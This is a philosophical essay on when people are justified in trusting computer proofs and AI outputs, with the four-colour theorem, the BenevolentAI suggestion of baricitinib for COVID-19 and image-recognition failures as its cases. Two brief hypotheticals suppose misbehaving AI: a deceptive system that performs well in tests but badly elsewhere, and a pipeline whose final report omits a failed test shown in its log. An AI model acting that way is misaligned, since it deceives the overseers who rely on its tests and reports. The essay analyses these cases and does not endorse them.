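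Appel and Haken proved unavoidability by hand, with a method called discharging. In a later and simpler version, each country with d neighbours starts with a charge of 10(6 − d), and Euler's formula implies that the charges add up to 120. The prover then moves charge between neighbouring countries according to fixed rules. This leaves the total unchanged, so at least one country ends with a positive charge, and the prover shows that a listed configuration always lies close to such a country. Appel and Haken needed 487 rules. In a 1986 article that Thomas quotes, they say that a reader has to face 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche with thousands of individual checks. They also acknowledge that nobody can check the whole proof without a computer, and that computer experiments helped them perfect some of its main ideas.

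### What later checking found

The best-documented errors in Appel and Haken's proof were in the part they did by hand, although much of the suspicion fell on the computer. Ulrich Schmidt checked about 40 per cent of the discharging argument and found mistakes, which Appel and Haken corrected. *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1996) gives two reasons why some mathematicians still had doubts. The first was that people could not check the computer's part by hand. The second, which bothered Robertson and his colleagues more, was that the hand part was so complicated and tedious that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it.

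In 1993 Robertson, Sanders and colleagues tried to read Appel and Haken's proof, "mainly for our own peace of mind", and soon gave up. To confirm the reducibility part alone, they would have had to write a good deal of software and type in descriptions of 1,478 graphs. They decided it would be easier to make their own proof by the same general method, which took them a year. Their proof has 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They still needed a computer for reducibility, so they ran two independent programs and compared the results. The unavoidability part runs to about 13,000 machine-readable lines, any one of which a person can check. In the full paper, *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1994, revised 1997), they estimate that checking this part takes a few months by hand or a few minutes by computer.

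Robertson and colleagues concede that some steps of their proof have to be taken on faith, because they have not proved that their compiler and hardware work correctly. They argue that a machine fault would go unnoticed only if it produced the same wrong answer on every run, with every compiler and operating system, and that this is far less likely than a human slip in the same amount of case-checking. This is a good answer to worries about hardware. But Gonthier points out that the most common cause of "computer error" is a mistake by the programmer, and running the same code again will not reveal it.

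Gonthier, then at Microsoft Research, set out to remove this weakness. In 2000 he produced a formal proof that part of the code from the 1990s was correct. This left open whether he had correctly specified what the code was supposed to do, and he concluded that the only remedy was to formalise the proof of the whole theorem. He finished in 2005, using Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, which mathematicians and AI companies have used to check some of the AI-written proofs of 2026. Gonthier's proof still contains a program that tests configurations, but also a proof that any configuration that passes the test is reducible.

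Someone who believes the theorem because of Gonthier's formal proof relies on Coq instead of Appel and Haken's programs, and Coq's success rate is much easier to estimate. Appel and Haken wrote their programs for one problem, so the programs had little record on anything else. Coq checks proofs from many parts of mathematics, and its users have had many chances to notice if it accepts bad ones. Anyone who trusts the formal proof also relies on the people who confirmed that the formal statement expresses the four-colour theorem, but a person can read a statement much more easily than 20 million cases.

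### Is the theorem an experimental result?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem has to change the concept of proof. Mathematicians expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through the whole argument and see that each step follows. Nobody has surveyed the reducibility calculation. People believe its result because they believe a machine ran a program correctly, and their evidence for that comes from engineering and experience. Tymoczko concluded that the proof relies, in effect, on an experiment. If he is right, mathematicians know the theorem roughly as physicists know the results of their measurements, rather than a priori, by reasoning alone.

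Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Simon, a mathematical genius on Mars. Simon first publishes proofs that the other Martians can follow. Later he announces results without proofs they can survey, and they trust him so much that they begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own arguments. Tymoczko thought appeals to computers have the same form, although people have better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon.

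A process reliabilist need not object to trusting Simon. He is in a better position than Norman the clairvoyant, because other people confirmed his early results. But they confirmed only results with proofs short enough for them to follow. Simon could be right nearly every time about those and much less often about results with longer proofs, where nobody would notice his mistakes.

Two replies appeared in 1980. Paul Teller argued that a proof need not be surveyable. Mathematicians want surveyable proofs so that they can check them, and a computer gives them another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that mathematicians had always relied on experience when they calculated. Someone who multiplies two large numbers in a proof trusts her arithmetic because it has worked before. If relying on a calculation makes a proof an experiment, then many proofs from before 1976 were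 experiments too.

Teller replies that whether a proof exists is a separate question from whether anyone has good reason to think so. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't answer most of Tymoczko's argument, because he was mainly concerned with people's grounds for belief. Detlefsen and Luker's reply is more damaging. Surveying a proof is also a process with a success rate, and the history of this theorem suggests that the rate isn't always high. Kempe's proof was short enough to survey, yet mathematicians took eleven years to find the gap. A well-tested program is probably more reliable than a person at checking millions of routine cases. A reader of a surveyable proof may also come to understand why the theorem is true, but process reliabilism concerns only whether she is justified in believing it.

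### Burge on accepting a printout

Tyler Burge accepts in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that mathematicians depend on computers, but denies that this makes their knowledge empirical. He distinguishes what someone needs in order to form a belief from what justifies it. A student needs her eyes to read a proof and her memory to hold the early lines while she reads the later ones. But the claim that her eyes and memory are working is not a premise of the proof, and she does not have to establish it before learning the theorem.

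Burge had extended this idea to other people's word in 1993. He held that a person is entitled to accept something that is presented to her as true and that she can understand, unless she has stronger reasons not to. By an entitlement he means a justification that a person can have without being able to state it. He argued that she has it because an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source, and reason is a guide to truth. In 1998 he applied this to computers. A printout reporting that a configuration is reducible is intelligible and presents something as true. Even if the machine has no mind, people designed it and wrote its program, so the message still comes from rational sources. A mathematician may therefore accept the printout without first studying the machine's track record, much as she may accept a colleague's word.

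Reasons for doubt override this default entitlement. Most adults already have reasons to doubt AI models, so they need evidence about the particular system, which the entitlement was supposed to make unnecessary. Burge also distinguishes the recipient's entitlement from the source's grounds. A mathematician who accepts the output of a faulty program may be entitled to her belief, but accepting it does not give her knowledge.

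Grindrod (2019), in *Computational beliefs*, doubts that Burge's 1993 argument applies to apps that use machine learning. People arguably have to tell the truth to some extent to take part in a community of rational beings, but an app is not a member of one. Grindrod imagines that an app of unknown origin appears on Bertrand's phone and displays a message saying that someone in California has read his article and was not impressed. Bertrand has no default justification for believing the message. A defender of Burge could say that Bertrand has a defeater, since he has no idea how an app could get information about what a reader in California thought. This reply is plausible, but it resembles Goldman's answer to Norman, and it leaves little role for default justification for anyone who knows much about software.

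Burge's appeal to the people behind the machine is more convincing for Appel and Haken's program than for a neural network. Appel and Haken understood why passing their test made a configuration reducible. Training adjusts a network's parameters until the network performs well, and nobody writes down the rule it ends up following. People wrote much of the text that a language model learns from, but they were not vouching for the new conclusions that someone would later draw from it.

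### Testifier or instrument

Machine testimony is a machine's output, taken as a statement that something is so and believed on that basis. This definition leaves open whether it is testimony in the ordinary sense. Grindrod thinks it is not, because an app has no beliefs and does not intend to communicate anything. A driver who checks Google Maps for traffic jams, which it detects from the locations of many phones, is using an instrument, like a thermometer. A web page found with a search engine is different, because a person usually wrote it. According to Grindrod, someone who uses an instrument needs a positive reason to trust it. The driver may have found the app accurate before, heard from a friend that it is, or inferred that a large company would not have released it otherwise.

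Billy Wheeler argued in 2020 that some robots can testify. He starts from reliabilism and holds that testifiers, unlike instruments, are capable of deception. An engineer can build a robot to deceive people, and Wheeler concludes that such a robot should count as a testifier. If pipelines can deceive in this sense, their owners need different tests from those used for instruments. A faulty thermometer is no more accurate during an inspection than at other times, but a deceptive system might perform well in tests and badly elsewhere.

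Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, also writing in 2020, proposed an intermediate category, quasi-testimony, for machines designed to meet norms modelled on those of human testimony. The differences they listed from human testimony include machines' use of scripts, their narrow contexts, and the way a small error in the input can cause a large error in the output. Language models are no longer limited to scripts and can produce new text on almost any subject. But the difference in errors still matters, because a user who has learned to judge people's competence may misjudge a machine that fails in unfamiliar ways.

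Responsibility is another difference. A colleague who wrongly tells Grindrod that the road is clear can be blamed, but when Google Maps makes the same mistake, there is nobody to blame in the colleague's place. Grindrod adds that a person who doesn't understand her thermometer can rely on others who do, but that there may be no one who understands a learning algorithm.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, divides instruments into two kinds and argues that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, fits neither. A Geiger counter is physically mediated, because radiation causes a charge in the tube whether or not the user understands why. Galileo could likewise trust and improve his telescopes without an adequate theory of refraction, because the light still took a reliable path through the lenses. A computer simulation is theoretically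 mediated, because scientists trust it on the basis of knowing which principles its procedure applies and when those principles hold. A trained network is not physically mediated, because no direct causal process connects the world to its output. It isn't theoretically mediated either, because scientists can write down every number in the network and still not know which general rules, if any, it applies.

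Experts are reliable for a different reason. They have good grounds for their claims, and other experts can examine those grounds. Most people rely on indirect signs that such grounds exist. Duede's example is a physicist who believes a theorem because the mathematician who proved it is well regarded and reviewers have checked the proof. Some signs are more personal. The computer scientist Richard Lipton writes in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) that he believes Appel and Haken's proof without first-hand knowledge of it, partly because he knows Appel's son. Duede accepts indirect signs only if the chain of trust ends with someone who has the evidence. He argues that even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them, so the chain never reaches such a person.

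Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but that a good test record alone is not enough. He expects part of the justification to come from experiments on the models themselves. By his standard, Appel and Haken's program is a theoretically mediated instrument. Nobody has gone through all the cases, but trust in the program ultimately rests on people who understand the procedure.

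His argument applies most directly to networks that produce only a prediction, such as a label for an image. A research pipeline often produces a derivation, code or a formal proof as well. A reader can examine these without knowing how the network arrived at them, just as she can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. But this helps with an unchecked result only if a reliable person or program actually examines it.

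### Where the process ends

A reliabilist also has to decide what counts as part of the process that produces a hearer's belief. On the traditional view, the process takes place in the hearer. She hears a statement, perhaps looks for signs of dishonesty or incompetence, and accepts it. The quality of her source counts as part of her surroundings, as the light does when she sees a tree.

Sanford Goldberg holds that when someone believes what a speaker tells them, the process that forms the belief extends into the speaker's mind. He compares testimony with memory, which cannot justify a belief that began as wishful thinking. He thinks testimony likewise only passes a belief on, so a failure in the speaker's mind can make the hearer's belief unjustified even if the hearer could not have detected that failure.

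Suppose a user accepts equal numbers of results from ten pipelines that she can't tell apart. Nine are right 98 per cent of the time, and the tenth is right half the time. Her acceptances are then right about 93 per cent of the time. If the process ends with her act of acceptance, and 90 per cent is reliable enough, she is justified in believing every result, including those from the bad pipeline. If the process extends into the source, she isn't justified in believing the bad pipeline's results. Suppose instead that nine pipelines are right 60 per cent of the time and the tenth is right 98 per cent of the time. Her acceptances are then right about 64 per cent of the time, so on the traditional view she isn't justified in believing even the good pipeline's results. Goldberg would probably agree, because he requires a competent hearer as well as a good source.

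A traditional reliabilist could avoid the first verdict by describing the process as accepting results from this particular pipeline. The two views would then give the same success rate. But Goldman distrusted definitions of a process that cover only one source, and a user who cannot tell the pipelines apart has no special procedure for any of them.

Goldberg excludes mere mechanisms, such as clocks, from the process that forms a belief. In a passage Grindrod quotes, he explains that a rational being has some control over how well its beliefs fit its evidence, so we can hold it responsible for them, whereas an instrument simply operates according to the laws of nature. On this view, when someone reads a clock, the process that forms her belief takes place entirely within her, although the clock's accuracy still affects how often she is right.

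Pipelines fall somewhere between instruments and human speakers. They retrieve papers, compare hypotheses and discard drafts, and people can judge whether each step was done well, even if the pipeline contains no agent responsible for it. Suppose a pipeline's log records a failed test that the final report omits. If the pipeline is only an instrument, the user's justification depends only on its overall success rate, and a log she has never seen does not defeat her belief. If the belief-forming process extends into the pipeline as it would into a human speaker, the omission counts against her belief, just as a colleague's belief would be unjustified if he ignored a failed test and then told her the result.

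These views apply to a real collection of results from a recent experiment. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a topic or field and access to papers and computing tools, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. A fresh agent reviewed each result. The two researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they do not claim that everything is correct or new.

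Suppose a reader believes one of the unreviewed results because the researchers found no major error in the reviewed ones. If the process that produces her belief includes only her own reasoning, her way of choosing what to accept must be reliable, which requires that the reviewed results resemble the rest. If the process also includes the swarm's work, the papers the agents read, their calculations and the fresh agent's review must be good enough too. If the swarm is an instrument, she needs evidence that it works on this kind of question. Burge's default will not help her much, because the researchers' own caution is a reason for doubt.

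Her position is better if the result is a theorem that a proof assistant has checked. She can then rely on the proof assistant instead of the swarm, provided someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the claim in the draft. If the draft has no formal proof, she still has to rely on the agents that wrote and reviewed it. The justification for two results from the same swarm can therefore depend on different processes.

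## Baricitinib and trust in the output of a black-box algorithm

The agents in Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment left derivations and code that someone could read. Many algorithms that scientists use are black boxes, which give only a prediction or a suggestion, and nobody can follow in detail how they arrive at it. The philosopher Juan Durán (2026) argues in *Beyond Transparency* that a person can be justified in believing a black box's output if the algorithm is reliable. Durán develops the argument with a case from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when a team using software from the company BenevolentAI proposed baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, as a treatment for the new disease.

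### How researchers found and tested the drug

Baricitinib inhibits JAK1 and JAK2, two enzymes that relay inflammatory signals inside cells. BenevolentAI's system stores medical information in a knowledge graph, a network that links diseases, genes, proteins and drugs. According to Durán, the links come from biomedical databases, data from the drug industry and relations that software extracted from research papers.

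Peter Richardson's team at BenevolentAI searched the graph for approved drugs that might stop the virus from entering cells. They concentrated on AAK1, an enzyme that helps cells take in material. In a letter to *The Lancet* in February 2020, they reported that the graph held 378 substances that inhibit AAK1. Of these, 47 were approved medicines, and six of those inhibited the enzyme strongly. The six included the cancer drugs sunitinib and erlotinib, but the team considered their side effects too serious. Baricitinib looked safer, and an ordinary dose would put enough of it in the blood to inhibit AAK1. It also binds GAK, another enzyme that helps cells take in material, and it might reduce the dangerous inflammation that some patients developed. The team suggested testing baricitinib in a trial.

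Ennio Favalli, a rheumatologist, objected to the suggestion, arguing that a drug that blocks JAK1 and JAK2 also weakens the body's interferon response, which fights viruses. Patients might become more vulnerable to other infections, such as shingles, especially those with weak immune systems. Durán reports that Richardson largely agreed with these concerns, and that further laboratory work supported the original suggestion.

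Three large randomised trials in hospital patients followed. In the American trial ACTT-2, all 1,033 patients received the antiviral remdesivir, and about half also received baricitinib. The median recovery time was seven days with baricitinib and eight without it. Within 28 days, 5.1 per cent of patients on baricitinib and 7.8 per cent of the others died, a difference that could have been due to chance. COV-BARRIER, which the drug's manufacturer sponsored, had 1,525 patients. It did not show that baricitinib kept patients from getting worse, which was its main aim, but 8.1 per cent of patients on baricitinib died within 28 days, against 13.1 per cent on placebo. In the British RECOVERY trial, with 8,156 patients, the figures were 12.4 per cent with baricitinib and 13.6 per cent with usual care alone. The RECOVERY investigators pooled nine trials of baricitinib and similar drugs, with almost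 12,000 patients, and estimated that the drugs reduced deaths by about a fifth.

### What justified belief before the trials

Durán asks whether Richardson's team was justified in believing that baricitinib was "a medically valid outcome for the issue at hand". The quoted phrase could mean that the drug was worth testing or that it would save lives, and the evidence in February 2020 supported the first belief much more strongly than the second.

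The team had good grounds for thinking baricitinib worth testing. Chemists had already measured how strongly it binds the relevant enzymes, doctors knew its side effects from arthritis patients, and there was a plausible account of how it could help. But drugs backed by such accounts often fail. Early in the pandemic, doctors also had reasons to hope that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine and the HIV drug combination lopinavir–ritonavir would help, and RECOVERY found that neither reduced deaths. If someone concludes that a drug will save lives because it ought to work on biological grounds, that process is not reliable enough to justify the belief.

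On Goldman's theory, whether someone's belief was justified in February 2020 depends on how reliable the process was and what defeaters she had at that time. The team turned out to be right, but that does not prove its process was reliable, nor does it make a belief that was a guess justified. If the trials had found no benefit, the graph, the laboratory data and the team's reasoning in February would all have been the same, and so would the reliability of the process.

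The trials can still provide some evidence about how good the process already was. But one success is weak evidence, and it is weaker still when people choose the example because it succeeded. Suppose that 50 teams each propose a drug, and each proposal independently has a 5 per cent chance of being right. There is about a 92 per cent chance that at least one team succeeds. Anyone who later picks out a successful team and infers that its method was reliable will usually be wrong.

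The trials also left part of the team's reasoning untested, because they measured recoveries and deaths rather than whether baricitinib kept the virus out of cells. Dexamethasone, a steroid that suppresses inflammation, also reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. Baricitinib may likewise have helped by suppressing inflammation, in which case the search for AAK1 inhibitors found a useful drug, but inhibiting AAK1 contributed little to its success.

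### Epistemic opacity

The American philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for the difficulty black boxes present. He defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. In practice, these are the steps she would have to examine to confirm that the result follows. Nobody can examine every step of a simulation that performs billions of operations, as a mathematician often can with a proof.

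The definition is relative to a person and a time, so a program may be opaque to its user and less so to its author. Humphreys attributed opacity to the speed of computation. A person could in principle examine each step if the computation ran slowly enough, but it would then take far too long to be useful. He concluded that computational science had to give up the demand for transparency and find another basis for trust.

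Many computer scientists have tried to make algorithms more transparent, often by building a second program that explains the output of the first. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that this moves the problem to the second program. Suppose a classifier labels a mole as cancerous, and the second program attributes the result to the mole's shape and colour. A doctor now needs a reason to think that this explanation correctly describes what the classifier did. If the second program is opaque too, she needs some other reason to trust it.

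Durán and Jongsma's objection succeeds against the view that an explanation is enough by itself. Explanations are still useful, since researchers can test an explaining program like any other, and Durán and Jongsma propose treating transparency as one sign of reliability among several. Explanations can also lead to checks that don't depend on the algorithm. BenevolentAI's graph linked baricitinib to AAK1, and a chemist can measure whether the drug inhibits that enzyme without knowing how the software found the link. In this respect the system was less of a black box than a network that outputs only a drug's name. How the software extracted relations from papers was harder to follow, but Richardson's team could read the extracted relations.

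### Computational reliabilism

Durán's alternative is computational reliabilism, the view that a belief in an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, even when its workings are opaque. He and Nico Formanek set it out in 2018 for computer simulations. In their version, if a person's belief about a simulation's result comes from a reliable computational process, the belief is justified. They named four sources of evidence for reliability:

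- Verification and validation. Verification compares a program's answers with known solutions to the same equations, and validation compares them with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which helps researchers tell whether a result reflects the core features of a model or is an artefact of its simplifications.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations of similar methods.
- The knowledge of experts who build and judge the system.

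Durán and Formanek also expected researchers to be able to give reasons for considering the process reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) therefore call the theory a hybrid in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. Its definition of justification is externalist, since only the actual reliability of the process counts, but its demand for reasons is internalist. That demand rules out anyone like Mr Truetemp, who has an accurate instrument but doesn't know he has it.

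Durán's 2026 chapter extends the theory to machine learning. A person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it, and a reliable system is one whose outputs are true most of the time. Durán counts an output as true if it is accurate enough for its purpose. The system includes the people and practices around the program as well as its code. He also understands reliability as a propensity, so an algorithm must tend to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not arisen, and not just have succeeded in the past.

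Durán holds that to be reliable in this sense, a system must have been built and maintained according to reliability indicators, which he now sorts into three families. The first covers technical performance, such as accuracy, testing and error handling. The second covers scientific practice, such as whether the program incorporates established theories and expert knowledge. The third is "the social construction of reliability", by which he means how a research community replicates, debates, and accepts or rejects outputs. He compares this to trust in a microscope, which depends on its optics, its user's skill and a community able to judge what the user reports.

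He warns that indicators vary in importance from case to case, can conflict and may become obsolete, and he gives no rule for weighing them. A decision-maker may conclude from a list of good practices that a system is better than its rivals, but she can't calculate from it whether the system is right 60 or 95 per cent of the time.

### The indicators applied to baricitinib

As evidence of technical performance, Durán points to best-first search, which explores a graph by always following the most promising path next. He says that it has a good record and made BenevolentAI's system more reliable. This is modest evidence at best. The 2018 article he cites, by Marwin Segler and colleagues, is about planning how to synthesise molecules, not choosing a drug for a new disease. A search method can also work perfectly on a graph that contains false links. A more relevant test would be to hide the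 known treatments for many other diseases from the system and count how often it ranked them highly.

The indicators of scientific practice favour the system more clearly. Its graph incorporated existing knowledge about diseases, genes and drugs, and specialists chose what to search for. BenevolentAI's researchers later described the method as "expert-augmented". To show why this matters, Durán imagines BenevolentAI*, a program that finds patterns in data without using any accepted biology. He thinks that if it suggested a drug, researchers would not be justified in believing the suggestion until they had connected it with what they knew about COVID-19 and run some clinical trials.

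This comparison supports giving more credence to a suggestion from the real system than to one from BenevolentAI*, but it doesn't show that the real system is usually right about which drugs save lives. If one in ten of a system's suggestions worked, compared with one in a hundred from other methods, the system would be excellent at finding candidates, but researchers would still be wrong to believe that any particular suggestion would work. Such a system could be reliable in Durán's sense only if its output meant something like "this drug is worth testing".

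For the social family, Durán uses the debate with Favalli, which made clear for which patients the drug might be dangerous and how much evidence doctors would need. The name "social construction" is misleading if it suggests that acceptance by a community makes an output true. Debate is valuable because critics may notice mistakes that the system and its owners share. But Favalli's objection and the laboratory tests were checks on a single suggestion after the system had produced it, so they could add little to anyone's estimate of the system's general reliability. By the time doctors had good reason to believe that baricitinib saved lives, their belief depended on the trials and would have been just as well justified however the drug had been chosen.

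Durán's treatment of another case raises the question of whether his theory is still reliabilist. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs and claimed it could tell criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means it would rank a criminal's photograph above a non-criminal's about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the network had picked up some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that belief in its verdicts would be unjustified however accurate it was, because the program used facial features alone and ignored everything scientists know about crime.

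A process reliabilist should reject the words "however accurate it was". If the network identified criminals correctly across the whole population, year after year, beliefs based on it would come from a reliable process. The better objection to the network is that its test gave little reason to expect such accuracy. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and circumstances, which a face doesn't show, so the network had probably learned something peculiar to the photographs. On this account, reliability is still what justifies belief, and the second family of indicators helps people judge whether a network that scores well on a test will also be accurate on new cases.

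### Track records and rare disasters

Duede argues that a record of success is not enough to justify trust in deep learning. He dismisses the field's overall record because nobody knows how many attempts to train a good model have failed. Even if someone did know, those failures would have no more bearing on a particular model than other models' successes would.

The record of a single model seems more promising, but models with the same test score can behave very differently in use. Developers usually train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest, and many different settings of a network can fit the same data equally well. Suppose two models are both right 95 per cent of the time on cases like those in the test. In real use, a fifth of the cases are of a new kind, on which one model is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. Their overall success rates are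 then 94 and 82 per cent, despite their equal test scores. Duede adds that in many fields extreme cases are too varied for any test set to cover well. Researchers can examine a traditional scientific model's assumptions to see where it will go wrong, but they usually cannot do this with an opaque network.

Duede is right that a test score alone does not justify trust in new conditions, but his argument is weaker against a record from the conditions of use. If the owner checks a random sample of the cases the model actually handles, the sample will include new kinds of case in roughly their true proportion, and she can learn from it without understanding the network. She must still decide which range of cases her claim covers, as Stefan Buijsman has argued, and a sample of a few hundred will probably miss an error that occurs once in ten thousand cases. The same limit applies to a human expert's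 record.

Such a record would have been hard to get for BenevolentAI's system. Each suggestion about a new disease may need a clinical trial to confirm or refute it, and in February 2020 nobody had a random sample of earlier pandemics to test the system on. Duede accepts that opacity does not matter when researchers can verify an output independently, as they did for baricitinib.

Humphreys raised a different difficulty, that one very serious error can stop people from considering an algorithm reliable even if it hardly changes the success rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, illustrates this with an imaginary program that has always identified the right suspect from a face and then identifies an innocent person. He replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator was inadequate, incorrect or missing. He also discusses a real case, the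 Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, but on the new rocket a number for horizontal velocity became too large for the space the program allowed it. Engineers had not adequately verified the software for the new flight path, so the missing indicator was verification.

The Ariane error revealed a whole class of flights on which the software would fail, but a single misidentification may reveal no such class. If a face-recognition program is right 9,999 times in 10,000, its users should have expected one disastrous mistake, and the other beliefs they based on its output are as well justified as before. They may still have excellent reasons to stop using the program to arrest people. Humphreys's objection is therefore more persuasive as an argument about action than about belief.

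### Testing algorithms as doctors test drugs

Doctors often don't know how a drug works but trust it because trials have shown that patients benefit. The bioethicist Alex John London pointed this out in 2019 and argued that medicine could treat opaque algorithms in a similar way.

Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, think that the comparison should inspire methods for machine learning but not determine them exactly. They adopt London and Jonathan Kimmelman's view that drug research produces both a drug and information about the dose, patients and outcomes for which it is beneficial. They also distinguish a treatment's reliability under the conditions researchers have established from its reliability when used somewhere new. The baricitinib trials enrolled hospital patients, for example, so they did not establish that the drug helps people who are mildly ill at home.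 For an algorithm, the corresponding information would include the data and equipment behind it, who is competent to use it, how its performance is measured and what it is intended for.

The baricitinib trials tested the drug, not the software that suggested it. A trial of the software would test many of its suggestions against those of experts working without it, to see which helped patients. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a breast-cancer screening trial that did test an AI system. Researchers randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their scans read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. Initial results, published in 2023, showed similar rates of cancer detection and a considerably lower workload for staff in the AI group. Such a trial gives a success rate for the combined process of reader and machine, which is what a reliabilist needs. It is practical for screening because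 each scan is cheap and thousands of women attend, but it would be enormously expensive for drug suggestions.

### The person who uses the output

Durán and Formanek define reliability as a property of a computational process, but a person holds the resulting belief. Schmidt and Blatt argue that people should therefore assess the whole process, including how the user interprets the output. Suppose a robot's screen displays "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while a developer who knows the software's limits will be more cautious. The reliability of a belief based on the output can therefore depend on who reads it.

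Schmidt and Blatt's main example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for emergency services. The map shows radiation only from solid objects, so a police officer who doesn't know this might wrongly conclude that a contaminated laboratory is safe. Most users cannot investigate such limits, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. The developers would describe to the certifiers the system's main parts, its foreseeable problems and what they have done about those problems.

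Their argument is sound, and it applies to baricitinib as well. A pharmacologist who read the *Lancet* letter would probably have concluded that the drug deserved a trial. Someone who saw only a headline about an AI finding a coronavirus treatment might have concluded that the drug worked. Both beliefs would have come from the same graph search, but the headline reader's way of forming beliefs would lead to many more mistakes.

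### Believing and acting

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the moral stakes affect how reliable a process must be to justify a belief. They draw on a debate about pragmatic encroachment, the idea that practical consequences can help determine whether someone knows something or is justified in believing it. In the standard example, a man remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays and decides to make his deposit then. Most people would say he knows the bank will be open if little depends on it, but if missing the deposit would be disastrous, many would say he does not know until he checks.

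An alternative is to let the stakes determine only what a person may do. On this view, the man's belief is equally justified in both cases, but when the stakes are high he should check anyway. Suppose two doctors read the same report on baricitinib and understand it equally well, but only one still treats patients. If stakes affect justification, the retired doctor might be justified in believing that the drug works while her colleague is not, even though they have the same evidence. It seems simpler to say that both are equally justified and that only the practising doctor has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to treat someone. On either view, a dangerous treatment requires more evidence than a harmless one.

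In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) also distinguish justified belief from justified action. They accept that a reliable model can justify belief even if nobody can explain its output, just as an expert bird-watcher can identify a bird without being able to describe how. But they deny that reliability morally justifies using a model to make serious decisions about people. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. A prisoner cannot argue with the program or tell it about circumstances it doesn't take into account, so the institution that uses it has to let him challenge his score and make someone answerable for it.

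They also complain that such a model can give a large group's rate of rearrest but cannot explain why a particular prisoner is likely to be rearrested. This complaint would count against much of medicine too. In RECOVERY, about one fewer patient died for every 80 who received baricitinib, and nobody can say which patients it saved. Doctors may still prescribe it, partly because patients can refuse it or mention an immune disorder, and partly because the doctor is responsible for the prescription. Smart and colleagues ask for these safeguards, and a high success rate cannot replace them.

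A true belief can also be a poor guide to action. Durán recounts a study by Rich Caruana and colleagues in which a neural network that predicted the risks of pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction fitted the data because hospitals had been giving those patients more intensive care. A hospital that used it to send people with asthma home would remove the care that had kept their risk low. The prediction was reliable under existing practice, but the doctors needed to know what would happen if they changed that practice.

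Durán and Jongsma hold that a justified belief in an algorithm's result is necessary but not sufficient for a doctor to act on it. For example, suppose an algorithm predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Two doctors who agree on the risk and both want to be safe can still disagree about what to do. One gives antibiotics immediately, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

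Justified belief may not always be necessary. Nobody had to believe that baricitinib saved lives in order to test it. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that it worked, and that the benefit of discovering an effective drug was 50 times the harm of a failed trial. The expected benefit of a trial would exceed the expected harm at any chance of success above about 2 per cent, so the trial would be worth running. Some doubt even helps to justify a trial ethically, because doctors generally consider it acceptable to assign patients to treatments at random only when experts are uncertain which treatment is better. Prescribing the drug to every patient in hospital required much stronger evidence, which the trials supplied.

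## An AI system outside its tested range and the choice of the relevant process

Most AI systems are more accurate on some inputs than on others. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman used this fact in 2023 to question how reliabilists calculate success rates. He imagines a user who believes whatever an AI system tells her about a picture she cannot see. The system reports that the picture contains a dog. In testing, it correctly labelled more than 90 per cent of the pictures its developers had kept out of its training. For a reliabilist, whether her belief is justified depends on how often the system is right, but that varies greatly with the kind of picture.

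### Accurate on some inputs, poor on most

An image-recognition network receives a picture as a list of pixel values. Most possible lists look like static, but the network usually labels them anyway, because developers rarely let it answer "nonsense". Tiny changes to an ordinary photograph can also mislead a network, and researchers have used them to make one call a yellow bus an ostrich. Alcorn and colleagues showed a network realistic pictures of vehicles in many positions. It recognised the typical positions perfectly but got 97 per cent of the possible positions wrong. It mistook a scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute and an overturned fire engine for a bobsleigh.

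A system can also become unreliable because the world changes. Before 2020, some programs accurately forecast what customers would buy. Then the pandemic began, people bought far more face masks and hand gel, and the forecasts failed. Fraud detectors had learned to flag sudden purchases of garden equipment, but these were no longer a good sign of fraud.

Buijsman's argument runs roughly as follows:

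1. People who simply believe an AI system's outputs are sometimes justified in doing so.
2. The process behind such a belief is "believing what this system outputs".
3. Over all possible inputs, that process is unreliable.
4. So if all possible inputs counted, these people would never be justified.
5. So reliabilists should measure reliability over a smaller range of inputs.

He means the conclusion to apply to every way of forming beliefs, and uses AI because its accuracy is easy to measure. To support the first step, he points out that image recognition helps cars drive themselves on motorways, and that a simple model can predict the prices of familiar kinds of house better than people can. The same model does worse than people on unfamiliar kinds, and in experiments, users who didn't know how it worked relied on it more for those houses.

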